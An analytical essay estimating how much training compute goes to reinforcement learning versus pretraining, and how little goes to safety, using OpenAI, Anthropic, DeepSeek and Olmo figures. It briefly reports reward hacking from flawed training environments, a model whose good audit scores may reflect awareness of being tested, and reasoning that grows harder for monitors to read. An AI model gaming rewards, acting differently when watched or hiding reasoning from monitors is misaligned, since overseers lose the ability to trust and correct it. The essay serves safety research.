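The three Sonnets improved by more than 10 points with no visible change in pretraining. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while their loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5, which had clearly better pretraining but little of the new reasoning training, scored 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted the stronger o3.

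### Why a capability gain does not reveal its cost

These comparisons are good evidence that something after pretraining made the models much more capable, and large-scale reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. They don't completely isolate its effect, because better fine-tuning data would also raise the score without changing the loss, and reasoning models use more compute each time they answer a question. Pretraining still matters as well. Rush reports that lowering a model's pretraining loss made Cursor's later reinforcement learning work better, which fits Pachocki's view that other methods draw on what the model learned in pretraining.

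Even if reinforcement learning accounts for all of a model's gain, the size of that gain is a poor guide to the compute used. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 gained another 6.5 points. By OpenAI's account, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1. If o1's compute is one unit, the nine additional units brought about 0.7 points each. Someone who estimated compute from the gains would wrongly conclude that the step from GPT-4o to o1 took more compute than the step from o1 to o3.

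Amodei's remark about the first million dollars fits this pattern. The 10-point improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet could have taken little compute if Anthropic was still on the steep early part of the curve, or a lot if it was already much further along. The scores therefore don't show what share of compute went to reinforcement learning for any Claude model.

### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

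Anthropic did publish one figure for compute. On the day of Kaplan's post, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish thought outsiders had overestimated the compute used in these runs and credited many recent gains to better algorithms.

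The company's motive was regulatory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both frontier AI laws, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for the models they cover, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026.

backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which matters for comparing training stages. The word "most" allows exceptions, however. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement, and guessed that Opus 5.5 also exceeded that amount.

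A ceiling on the whole run's compute also limits reinforcement learning, but only very loosely. In the earlier example, a model with 50 billion active parameters trained on coding episodes of 50,000 tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, half of 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for 2.5 billion such episodes, about 3,000 times the example's 800,000. A run below the ceiling could be almost entirely pretraining or mostly reinforcement learning.

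A final training run may reveal little about a company's spending. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. Yet he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. Much of the compute developers use to learn how to do reinforcement learning will therefore not be counted in the total for a released model.

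### Kaplan's warning about limits on pretraining

Kaplan mainly argued against using loss as the basis for a shared limit. If companies could not lower their pretraining loss further, they would have a strong reason to take smaller base models and apply much more intense reinforcement learning to them. They might even slip ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, which would evade the limit and make any published split between pretraining and reinforcement learning compute meaningless.

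Companies could also raise their models' measured loss at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. For example, changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining can do this without harming the finished model.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki had acknowledged, including that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. They still think limiting perplexity would be better than having no limit, though worse than other ways of slowing AI development.

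Kaplan thinks a shift towards reinforcement learning is both likely and dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can lead to reward hacking, which more intense training makes worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to such faulty environments.

Kaplan supported the claim that stronger pretraining is the safer route with results from Anthropic's automated alignment audits, which score how often a model misbehaves (lower is better). Among four models post-trained in the same batch, scores improved with each stronger base model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If the pattern is real, alignment depends partly on the base model, and two models could behave differently after identical alignment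 training.

Four models from one company are weak support for that, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behavior. The four models shared a batch but did not necessarily receive the same amount of reinforcement learning, and without knowing whether they did, one can't separate its effect from that of pretraining.

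Further pretraining also carries a risk. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning text on request. Kaplan responds that better pretraining also improves the monitors. On balance, he thinks it is riskier to restrict only pretraining and let reinforcement learning grow. Nevertheless, in Anthropic's most recent act of restraint, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

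### No figures for safety training

None of these statements includes a figure for the compute, tokens or episodes used for safety or character training. Anthropic's models learn honesty and coding in the same reinforcement learning stage, so even a precise figure for that stage would combine alignment training with capability RL. Cursor says it worked on Composer 2.5's behaviour, but its examples are communication style and how much effort the model puts into a task.

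Commercial secrecy explains only part of this silence, because Pachocki and McCandlish both said that their disclosures would help competitors and published them anyway. Both were responding to a debate about how to slow the growth of capabilities, which doesn't require knowing how much honesty training a model received.

The statements make it more likely that the safety share has fallen. Suppose that o1's reinforcement learning used equal amounts of compute for safety and capability, which surely overstates safety's share. If OpenAI then increased only the capability part tenfold, safety's share of reinforcement learning would have dropped from 50% to 9%. To keep the share constant, OpenAI would have had to increase safety training tenfold too, which it has never reported doing. But if safety training produces steep early gains, as reasoning training did, most of its benefit could come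 from the first small amount of compute, and a falling share would not by itself show that models were learning to behave less well.

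## Outside estimates of reinforcement learning compute

OpenAI never disclosed how much compute o1's reinforcement learning used, so analysts guess that figure and multiply it by the tenfold increase OpenAI reported for o3. They also use company accounts, benchmark charts, and experiments on models small enough to train many times.

### From a hundredth of pretraining towards parity

Ord estimates that training the first reasoning models took something like 1.01 times as much compute as training their base models, so reinforcement learning used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 then brings that share to about 10%, and the total to about 1.1 times pretraining compute.

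Ord estimates GPT-5's reinforcement learning compute less directly, from the number of tokens it uses. On a software benchmark and a science benchmark, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score. Since o1 had needed about three times as many as o3, Ord suggests that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. That would make r about 1, or parity with pretraining. But a better base model or better data could also have reduced the number of tokens needed. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to parity but not quite there.

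The estimate depends on the 0.01 figure, which is a round guess. Epoch AI guessed more loosely that o1's reinforcement learning used less than a tenth as much compute as its pretraining. By that guess, o3's could have used up to as much compute as pretraining. Most observers thought it used much less. SemiAnalysis, discussing o3's abilities, described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining, but neither it nor the others had seen OpenAI's compute logs.

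A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds much more to the total once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. On Ord's figures, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by only 9%. The same increase from parity would raise the total from 2 to 11 times the compute used for pretraining. Ord also argues from OpenAI's charts that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when answering takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Both points give developers a reason to scale reinforcement learning more slowly, but neither shows that any developer has done so.

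Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also starts from a post-training share of about 1%. It estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can now spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, which raises post-training's share of the total from 1% to 9%.

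Those dollar amounts are illustrative. In a footnote, Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimates cost around $500 million. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI got better returns from post-training but did not have time to scale it up on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller one. Scaling it up on the larger model would have required more experiments and training data, and each attempt at a task would have used more compute. Developing GPT-5 probably still cost more overall, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

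Epoch AI also mentions an estimate that developers can increase reasoning post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it was 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024, at that rate it would have matched pretraining compute by May 2025 and reached ten times that amount by September 2025. But in its essay that month, Epoch AI still expected post-training to dominate the training budget "soon", so reasoning training either started from much less than 1% or grew more slowly.

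### Converting operations into dollars

Some estimates use money instead of FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, convert one into the other with a formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Denain and Wu assume the chip is NVIDIA's H800, whose peak speed is known. For most of the models, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They have to guess the other inputs, including a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and, for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a utilisation (the fraction of peak speed the chip reaches in practice) of 15–35%. They then draw 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to see how far the result varies.

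They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. Their main text gives a range of 5–20% but their appendix gives 1–10%, and the difference greatly affects the resulting estimate.

As an example, a model might use 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and another 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges are about $2.12 per GPU-hour and 23% utilisation in pretraining. At those values, pretraining takes 1.2 million GPU-hours and costs $2.6 million. Reinforcement learning costs about $6 million with the utilisation figure in the main text, or $19 million with the one in the appendix. It therefore accounts for 70% or 88% of the total cost, although it uses only half of the operations.

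The same assumptions affect how to read xAI's chart for Grok 4, which showed reinforcement learning using roughly as much compute as pretraining. If the chart compared GPU-hours, reinforcement learning used about 44% as many operations as pretraining under the main text's utilisation assumptions, and 14% under the appendix's.

### Final runs as a share of research spending

Denain and Wu used this method to compare the cost of final training runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents for their stock-market listings. The last column shows each total multiplied by the share.

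| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI's total is partly a guess. Epoch AI started from reported figures of $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for one year's amortisation of research compute. It assumed that OpenAI spread research costs over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute, which brought the total to $5 billion. If OpenAI spread them over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would be about 7% of it.

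MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. Three companies with estimates this uncertain are too few to test whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively more on final runs, as one might expect since they can copy what works instead of discovering it.

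These figures are also shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

The split within a final run is a poor guide to the split of a company's R&D compute spending, because most of that spending goes to other work. If alignment training took 1% of the cost of final runs at a company with OpenAI's 2024 proportions, it would account for about 0.1% of the company's R&D compute spending. The 90.4% spent outside final runs could include a large safety programme or none, so safety's overall share could in principle be anything from 0.1% to 90.5%. Similarly, if capability RL made up half the cost of final runs, it would account for about 5% of R&D compute spending, plus an unknown amount in trial runs and experiments.

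### The best split in small chess models

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues studied how much reinforcement learning a developer should want. They used chess, where they could repeat the training many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning made of possible continuations, and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move in the solution and 0 otherwise.

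For the main comparison, they used models of four sizes and started reinforcement learning from versions with different amounts of pretraining. They summarised the results in a joint scaling law:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

The score is the fraction of puzzles a model solves with one attempt, C is its reinforcement learning compute, and C₀ is a reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at C₀, which is higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The slope g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. More pretraining therefore raises the score at a given C and increases the gain from further reinforcement learning.

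The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. In the actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted law gives a best share of about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model does.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. If each tenfold increase in compute added p points to the score when spent on pretraining and g points when spent on reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning would be g ÷ (p + g) at any budget. With p = 20 and g = 5, it would be 20%. But pretraining has diminishing returns. If p fell to 13 and g stayed at 5, the best share would rise to 28%.

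These percentages may not apply to frontier models. Shen and colleagues extended their law to budgets of 10²¹ FLOP, but Anthropic gave a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models, which is 100,000 times higher. The law also represents the gains from reinforcement learning as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which approximates only part of an S-shaped curve. It will therefore overstate the gains when a model nears its limit.

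Chess is also much simpler than language. The models used a vocabulary of 81 tokens, needed no knowledge of the world, and trained on puzzles with exact answers. Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss also predicted the results of reinforcement learning in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, but they warn against treating their chess figures as quantitative predictions for language models.

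Even in chess, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning depends on how success is measured. When a model had 16 attempts and needed only one to be right, reinforcement learning helped the larger models very little, and further pretraining was often a better use of compute. Reinforcement learning's share also depends on whether compute is counted in operations or GPU-hours. At the utilisations Denain and Wu assume, reinforcement learning that performs 28% of the operations would take 47% or 74% of the GPU-hours.

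### The return of pretraining in 2026

Reinforcement learning appeared to drive most of the progress in 2025, but its effect is hard to separate from those of longer reasoning and more compute per answer, because developers began increasing all three within the same few months. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's gain over GPT-4o. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting.

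OpenAI's loss data suggest that pretraining has contributed more since then. The trend that Cotra and Denain fitted for METR bends sharply downwards in February 2026, even though they left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Mowshowitz says the improvement began with GPT-5.3. If language models resemble the chess models in this respect, lower pretraining loss would also have raised the scores that OpenAI's models reached after reinforcement learning.

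But lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more pretraining compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against training FLOP, and suggested that some future gains may come from choices such as how much code to include in the data. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so a model trained on more code could reach a lower loss without more compute.

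LessWrong user gw thinks the bend mostly reflects OpenAI's particular history (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute that had become available in the meantime. The rapid fall in loss would then be partly a one-off, but OpenAI's pretraining runs would still have grown. Its ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining could have fallen in 2026 even if it did more of both.

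In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. But its pretraining loss also fell in 2026, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of its recent progress.

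In OpenAI's data, broad capability indexes did not accelerate when loss did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If they are right, a change in a capability index is a poor guide to how much a model's pretraining has improved.

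### The ratio from 2024 to 2026

The table gives rough ranges for reinforcement learning compute divided by pretraining compute, in FLOP, for final training runs.

| Year | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 0.01 for o1, and probably below 0.1 | High that it was small; low in the exact figure |
| 2025 | Roughly 0.1 for o3, and up to 1 for Grok 4 | Moderate that it rose about tenfold or more; low for any one model |
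| 2026 | Perhaps 0.1 to several times pretraining | Low |

The range for 2026 is wide because the evidence conflicts. Post-training reportedly took more compute than pretraining for Cursor's Composer 1.5, but the model it was built on may have been small. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning now take far more compute than pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, but its estimate covers everything the two companies run, including experiments. Pretraining compute for frontier models may also have grown again.

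All of these ratios combine capability RL with any safety training done by reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI's older figure gives a rough upper limit on alignment training. If all post-training before September 2024 took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, the alignment training within it took no more than that, however broadly one defines it. If a developer kept alignment training at that limit while capability RL grew, alignment training would make up at most 9% of the two combined when capability RL reached a tenth of pretraining compute, and at most 1% when it equaled pretraining compute.

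## What the training reports of open models show

Some developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, publish their training costs and data counts. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate roughly what share of post-training compute goes to safety, which they can't do for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The fullest estimate is possible for DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek has published its GPU-hours, prompt counts, training steps and average example lengths.

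### What R1 cost to train

DeepSeek built R1 on the pretrained base of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining that base on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU hours to teach V3 to handle longer texts. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or about 0.2% of the total.

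R1 took far more compute. The costs appear in the supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper.

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

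R1-Zero, which took more than two thirds of the hours, was an experiment in training a base model by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, so none of this compute went to safety or helpfulness. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek then used it to draft the first reasoning examples for R1, so its hours belong in R1's total only if one counts data generation. Including R1-Zero's hours, the total is 5.5% of the hours used for pretraining. That total excludes earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, run on older A100 chips.

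The figures also allow a rare check on what share of their peak speed chips reach during reinforcement learning. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps at about 9.7 GPU-hours each, and each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. If an attempt averaged 6,500 tokens, the rule of 8 FLOP per parameter per token, applied to the model's 37 billion active parameters, implies that the chips reached about 3% of their peak speed. Attempts would have had to average about 11,500 tokens for the chips to reach 5%. R1-Zero fits the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges for reinforcement learning (1–10%) better than the higher one.

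### Safety's share of R1's training

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmless answers only in the last of its four training stages. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, that stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training against these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In the example it published, the reward rose over several hundred steps while the model got worse at competitive programming.

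That example involved the helpfulness reward model, and DeepSeek describes no such failure for the safety reward model. But the two were used together in training, so a weakness in the helpfulness reward probably also shortened the safety training.

Counting prompts is the simplest way to estimate safety's share. DeepSeek lists 26,000 reinforcement learning prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general ones. It also describes 12,000 questions about harmlessness but doesn't make clear whether the 66,000 include them. The harmlessness questions make up 8.2% of all prompts if they are included and 7.6% if they are separate.

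However, R1 can't have been trained on most of the 78,000 questions about helpfulness or harmlessness. DeepSeek kept most settings from the first reinforcement learning stage, so each step presumably covered 32 questions again. At that rate, the last 400 steps could have covered at most 12,800 questions, about a sixth of the total.

A compute estimate needs four more assumptions:

- The harmlessness questions come on top of the 66,000 general ones.
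- In the lower case, DeepSeek drew the last 12,800 questions from all 158,000 prompts in proportion. In the higher case, it drew only from the 78,000 general and harmlessness prompts.
- Answers were as long as those in R1's fine-tuning data, which averaged 1,420 tokens for general prompts and 6,470 for reasoning problems.
- A step took as many GPU-hours as it did for R1-Zero. The final stage then used about 16,600 of R1's 41,000 hours, which the calculation divides in proportion to tokens.

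| | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness share of the last 12,800 questions | 7.6% | 15.4% |
| Harmlessness questions | 970 | 1,970 |
| Episodes, at 16 per question | 15,600 | 31,500 |
| Harmlessness tokens | 22 million | 45 million |
| All tokens in the final stage | 5.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Safety share of the final stage's tokens | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety share of R1's 41,000 GPU-hours | 0.17% | 0.39% |

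By this estimate, harmlessness accounted for about 8% of R1's reinforcement learning prompts but 0.2–0.4% of the compute for R1 itself, or 70 to 160 GPU-hours. DeepSeek ran 512 chips at once, so that equals 8 to 19 minutes of the cluster's time. The share falls to 0.05–0.11% if the total includes R1-Zero and data creation, and to 0.002–0.006% if it also includes the pretraining of V3.

The assumed answer length is the least certain input. Refusals can be much shorter than 1,420 tokens, and careful reasoning about a borderline request can be longer. If the harmlessness answers were three times as long as assumed, safety's share would roughly triple.

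The prompt list may also be incomplete. R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps covered 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the list includes only 80,000 reasoning questions. If the larger number is right for R1 too, the lower estimate falls by almost half.

These figures leave out two kinds of safety training. The first is the training of the safety reward model on 106,000 labelled answers. If that model was as large as R1 and the answers averaged 1,420 tokens, training it took two and a half to five times as many operations as R1's own harmlessness episodes. Including this training and the scoring of R1's answers raises safety's share to roughly 1.1–1.5%. That share is probably too high, because it assumes that an operation takes as long in ordinary training as in reinforcement learning. Most of the safety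 compute in this estimate went into training the reward model. The argument from unequal spending concerns the training R1 itself received, so the earlier, smaller figure is the relevant one.

The second is supervised fine-tuning, for which DeepSeek does not report how many examples concern safety. R1's main fine-tuning set has 804,745 examples, and any safety examples are presumably among the 177,812 general ones, which include creative writing, role-play and factual questions. The general examples make up 22% of the set's examples but only 5.9% of its tokens.

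If a tenth of the general examples were about safety, that tenth would have used about as much compute as the harmlessness episodes. If all of them were, which is impossible, they would account for 3–4% of the operations in fine-tuning and the final stage combined. Safety's share would therefore stay below about 6% even with the reward model included.

Counting all the preference training in the last 400 steps as alignment, for helpfulness as well as harmlessness, raises the share only a little, to about 1–3% of R1's GPU-hours. DeepSeek also gave R1 extra reward for reasoning in the right language, which it justified by human preference even though the reward slightly hurt performance. If every episode with such a reward counted in full as alignment training, nearly all of R1's reinforcement learning would qualify.

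### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the model's post-training budget at more than 10% of its pretraining cost. In another passage, DeepSeek applies the same figure to reinforcement learning alone. It doesn't define the pretraining cost, but V3.2 descends from V3 and has the same number of parameters. If DeepSeek means V3's original pretraining, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, which is over 50 times what V3's post-training used a year earlier and nearly twice what all the work on R1 used.

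Much of the new training data consists of agent tasks. DeepSeek lists 50,275 web search tasks, 24,667 software engineering tasks, 5,908 code interpreter tasks and 4,417 general tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget. An agent episode that filled V3.2's 128,000-token limit would use as many tokens as 90 harmlessness answers of the length assumed for R1.

DeepSeek probably used more compute on harmlessness for V3.2 than for R1. For V3.2, it moved what it calls human alignment into the same stage as reasoning and agent tasks, partly because models trained in separate stages tend to forget what they learned earlier. That stage ran for thousands of steps, while R1's preference rewards applied for only 400. If DeepSeek had used no more compute on harmlessness than it did for R1, safety's share of V3.2's post-training compute would be at most 0.06%. A model graded V3.2's general answers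 against criteria written for each prompt, but DeepSeek does not say how many of those prompts concerned safety.

For an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, DeepSeek used only reasoning data in reinforcement learning. At that stage, its alignment share was zero.

The newer models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) are harder still to analyse. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek describes the post-training in detail but gives no comparable total for it. It dropped the mixed reinforcement learning stage and instead trained the final model to imitate more than ten specialists, minimising

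loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(final model ‖ specialist i).

The weight wᵢ reflects how important DeepSeek considers specialist i. A larger weight would give a specialist in safe behaviour more influence without using any extra compute, so even a full list of weights would not show what share of compute went to safety. Calculating that share would require the number of tokens used with each specialist and the compute used to train it.

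V4 also grades its own answers to questions that a program can't check, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's grading. Learning to judge the safety of an answer may also make the model better at judging other qualities, so this compute is hard to classify as safety or capability.

### Counting safety examples in open data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, publishes its training data as well as its model weights, so outsiders can count the safety examples. It released the Tülu 3 recipe in 2024 and has reused much of that data in its OLMo models.

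*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much a count of safety data depends on the method. The researchers repeatedly trained small models on the data that Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 1B, which comprises 866,138 fine-tuning examples from a version of the Tülu 3 mixture and 378,301 preference pairs. None of the sources of preference pairs has a safety label, so a count by label finds no safety pairs. But the researchers found exact copies of safety prompts from the fine-tuning data in 14,534 pairs, or 3.8%. The true number may be higher, because an exact search misses reworded prompts.

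The Olmo 3 models followed in late 2025. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, reports that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version used 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Some of the fine-tuning examples come from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) removed all of these, along with every reply that opened with a refusal, to substitute its own safety data.

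The replacement data included harmless requests worded much like the harmful ones. Without them, almost all the short requests the model saw, such as "Write..." or "Explain...", would have been paired with refusals. These examples teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but a count of harmful prompts would leave them out.

Some training examples on dangerous subjects teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports several in Olmo 3's data. It also reports that preference training made the model less robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. If such examples were counted as safety data, training that made the model less safe would increase the safety share.

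Ai2 also released the model from each stage, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares how often these models gave unsafe answers on two tests. Unlike the Instruct version, the Think version reasons at length before it answers.

| Olmo 3 7B after | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | SORRY-Bench, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | AILuminate, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
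| Pretraining | 39.0% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (final model) | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Preference training came next and made both versions less safe. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning then more than made up for this loss in the Think version, but only partly in the Instruct version. On AILuminate, both final models gave more unsafe answers than they had after fine-tuning.

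The fine-tuning also took little compute. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model with the same number of Instruct examples as Olmo 3, reports 3.4 billion tokens for them. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and only some of those 3.4 billion tokens come from safety examples. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's Think version came to 45.4 billion tokens, 13 times as many, yet that version gave more unsafe answers than the Instruct version.

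The two versions differ in data and objectives as well as in reasoning, so the comparison can't show that training on long reasoning made Think less safe. Both tests use harmful requests much like those that safety training covers, so they show that a little compute can teach a model to refuse such requests, but not how it would behave in an unfamiliar agent task.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports compute as elapsed time. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, with 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training. If the whole cluster was busy for those 9 days, post-training took about 221,000 GPU-hours. That figure is too high for a final training run alone, because Ai2 ran each stage several times to find good settings. It excludes the additional reinforcement learning that Ai2 later used to produce Olmo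 3.1.

### Two small models with opposite recipes

Two small teams published compute figures for 2026 models of similar size. Both started from other companies' open models and adapted them to languages with relatively little training data, but they divided their post-training very differently.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. For the two together, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 86% of the total, while fine-tuning took 154 and preference training took 129. Continued pretraining took a further 302 hours on Google's TPU chips, which aren't directly comparable to GPU-hours.

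The team relied on reinforcement learning partly because it had no original examples of reasoning in Cantonese. Fine-tuning on a limited set of machine-translated examples cut the larger model's reasoning to about a tenth of its former length and lowered its scores. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The reward multiplied the task score by a factor for reasoning in Cantonese and in traditional characters, so a correct answer in the wrong language earned less.

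The models got much of their alignment without any training. Alibaba publishes both a pretrained Qwen3 and a version that can follow instructions. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the weights of the first from those of the second, and added the difference to their own pretrained model:

new weights = Cantonese pretrained weights + (Qwen3 instruct weights − Qwen3 base weights).

The report credits this step with teaching both instruction following and alignment, and lists it as using zero device-hours. A safety share calculated from the report's compute figures would therefore leave out whatever compute Alibaba used to align Qwen3.

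*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gnani.AI trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano for eight Indian languages. The team used about 17,205 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 763 for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model, so reinforcement learning made up 4% of the two combined. These figures leave out discarded runs and experiments. The Cantonese team used about 6 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for each GPU-hour of fine-tuning and preference training, more than a hundred times the Indian team's ratio of about 0.04.

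The short reinforcement learning run at Gnani.AI improved mathematics, science and instruction following, but it also led the model to answer in English when it should have used an Indian language. The rewards did not require the model to answer in the requested language. When it had to find answers in Indian-language passages, the share of its answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model could apparently still read these languages, because accuracy roughly doubled among the answers still in the right script, although those may have been the easier ones. After 17,205 hours of fine-tuning, the model still usually answered in the right language, but 763 hours of reinforcement learning largely undid this habit. In a separate experiment, a reward for using the right language restored it.

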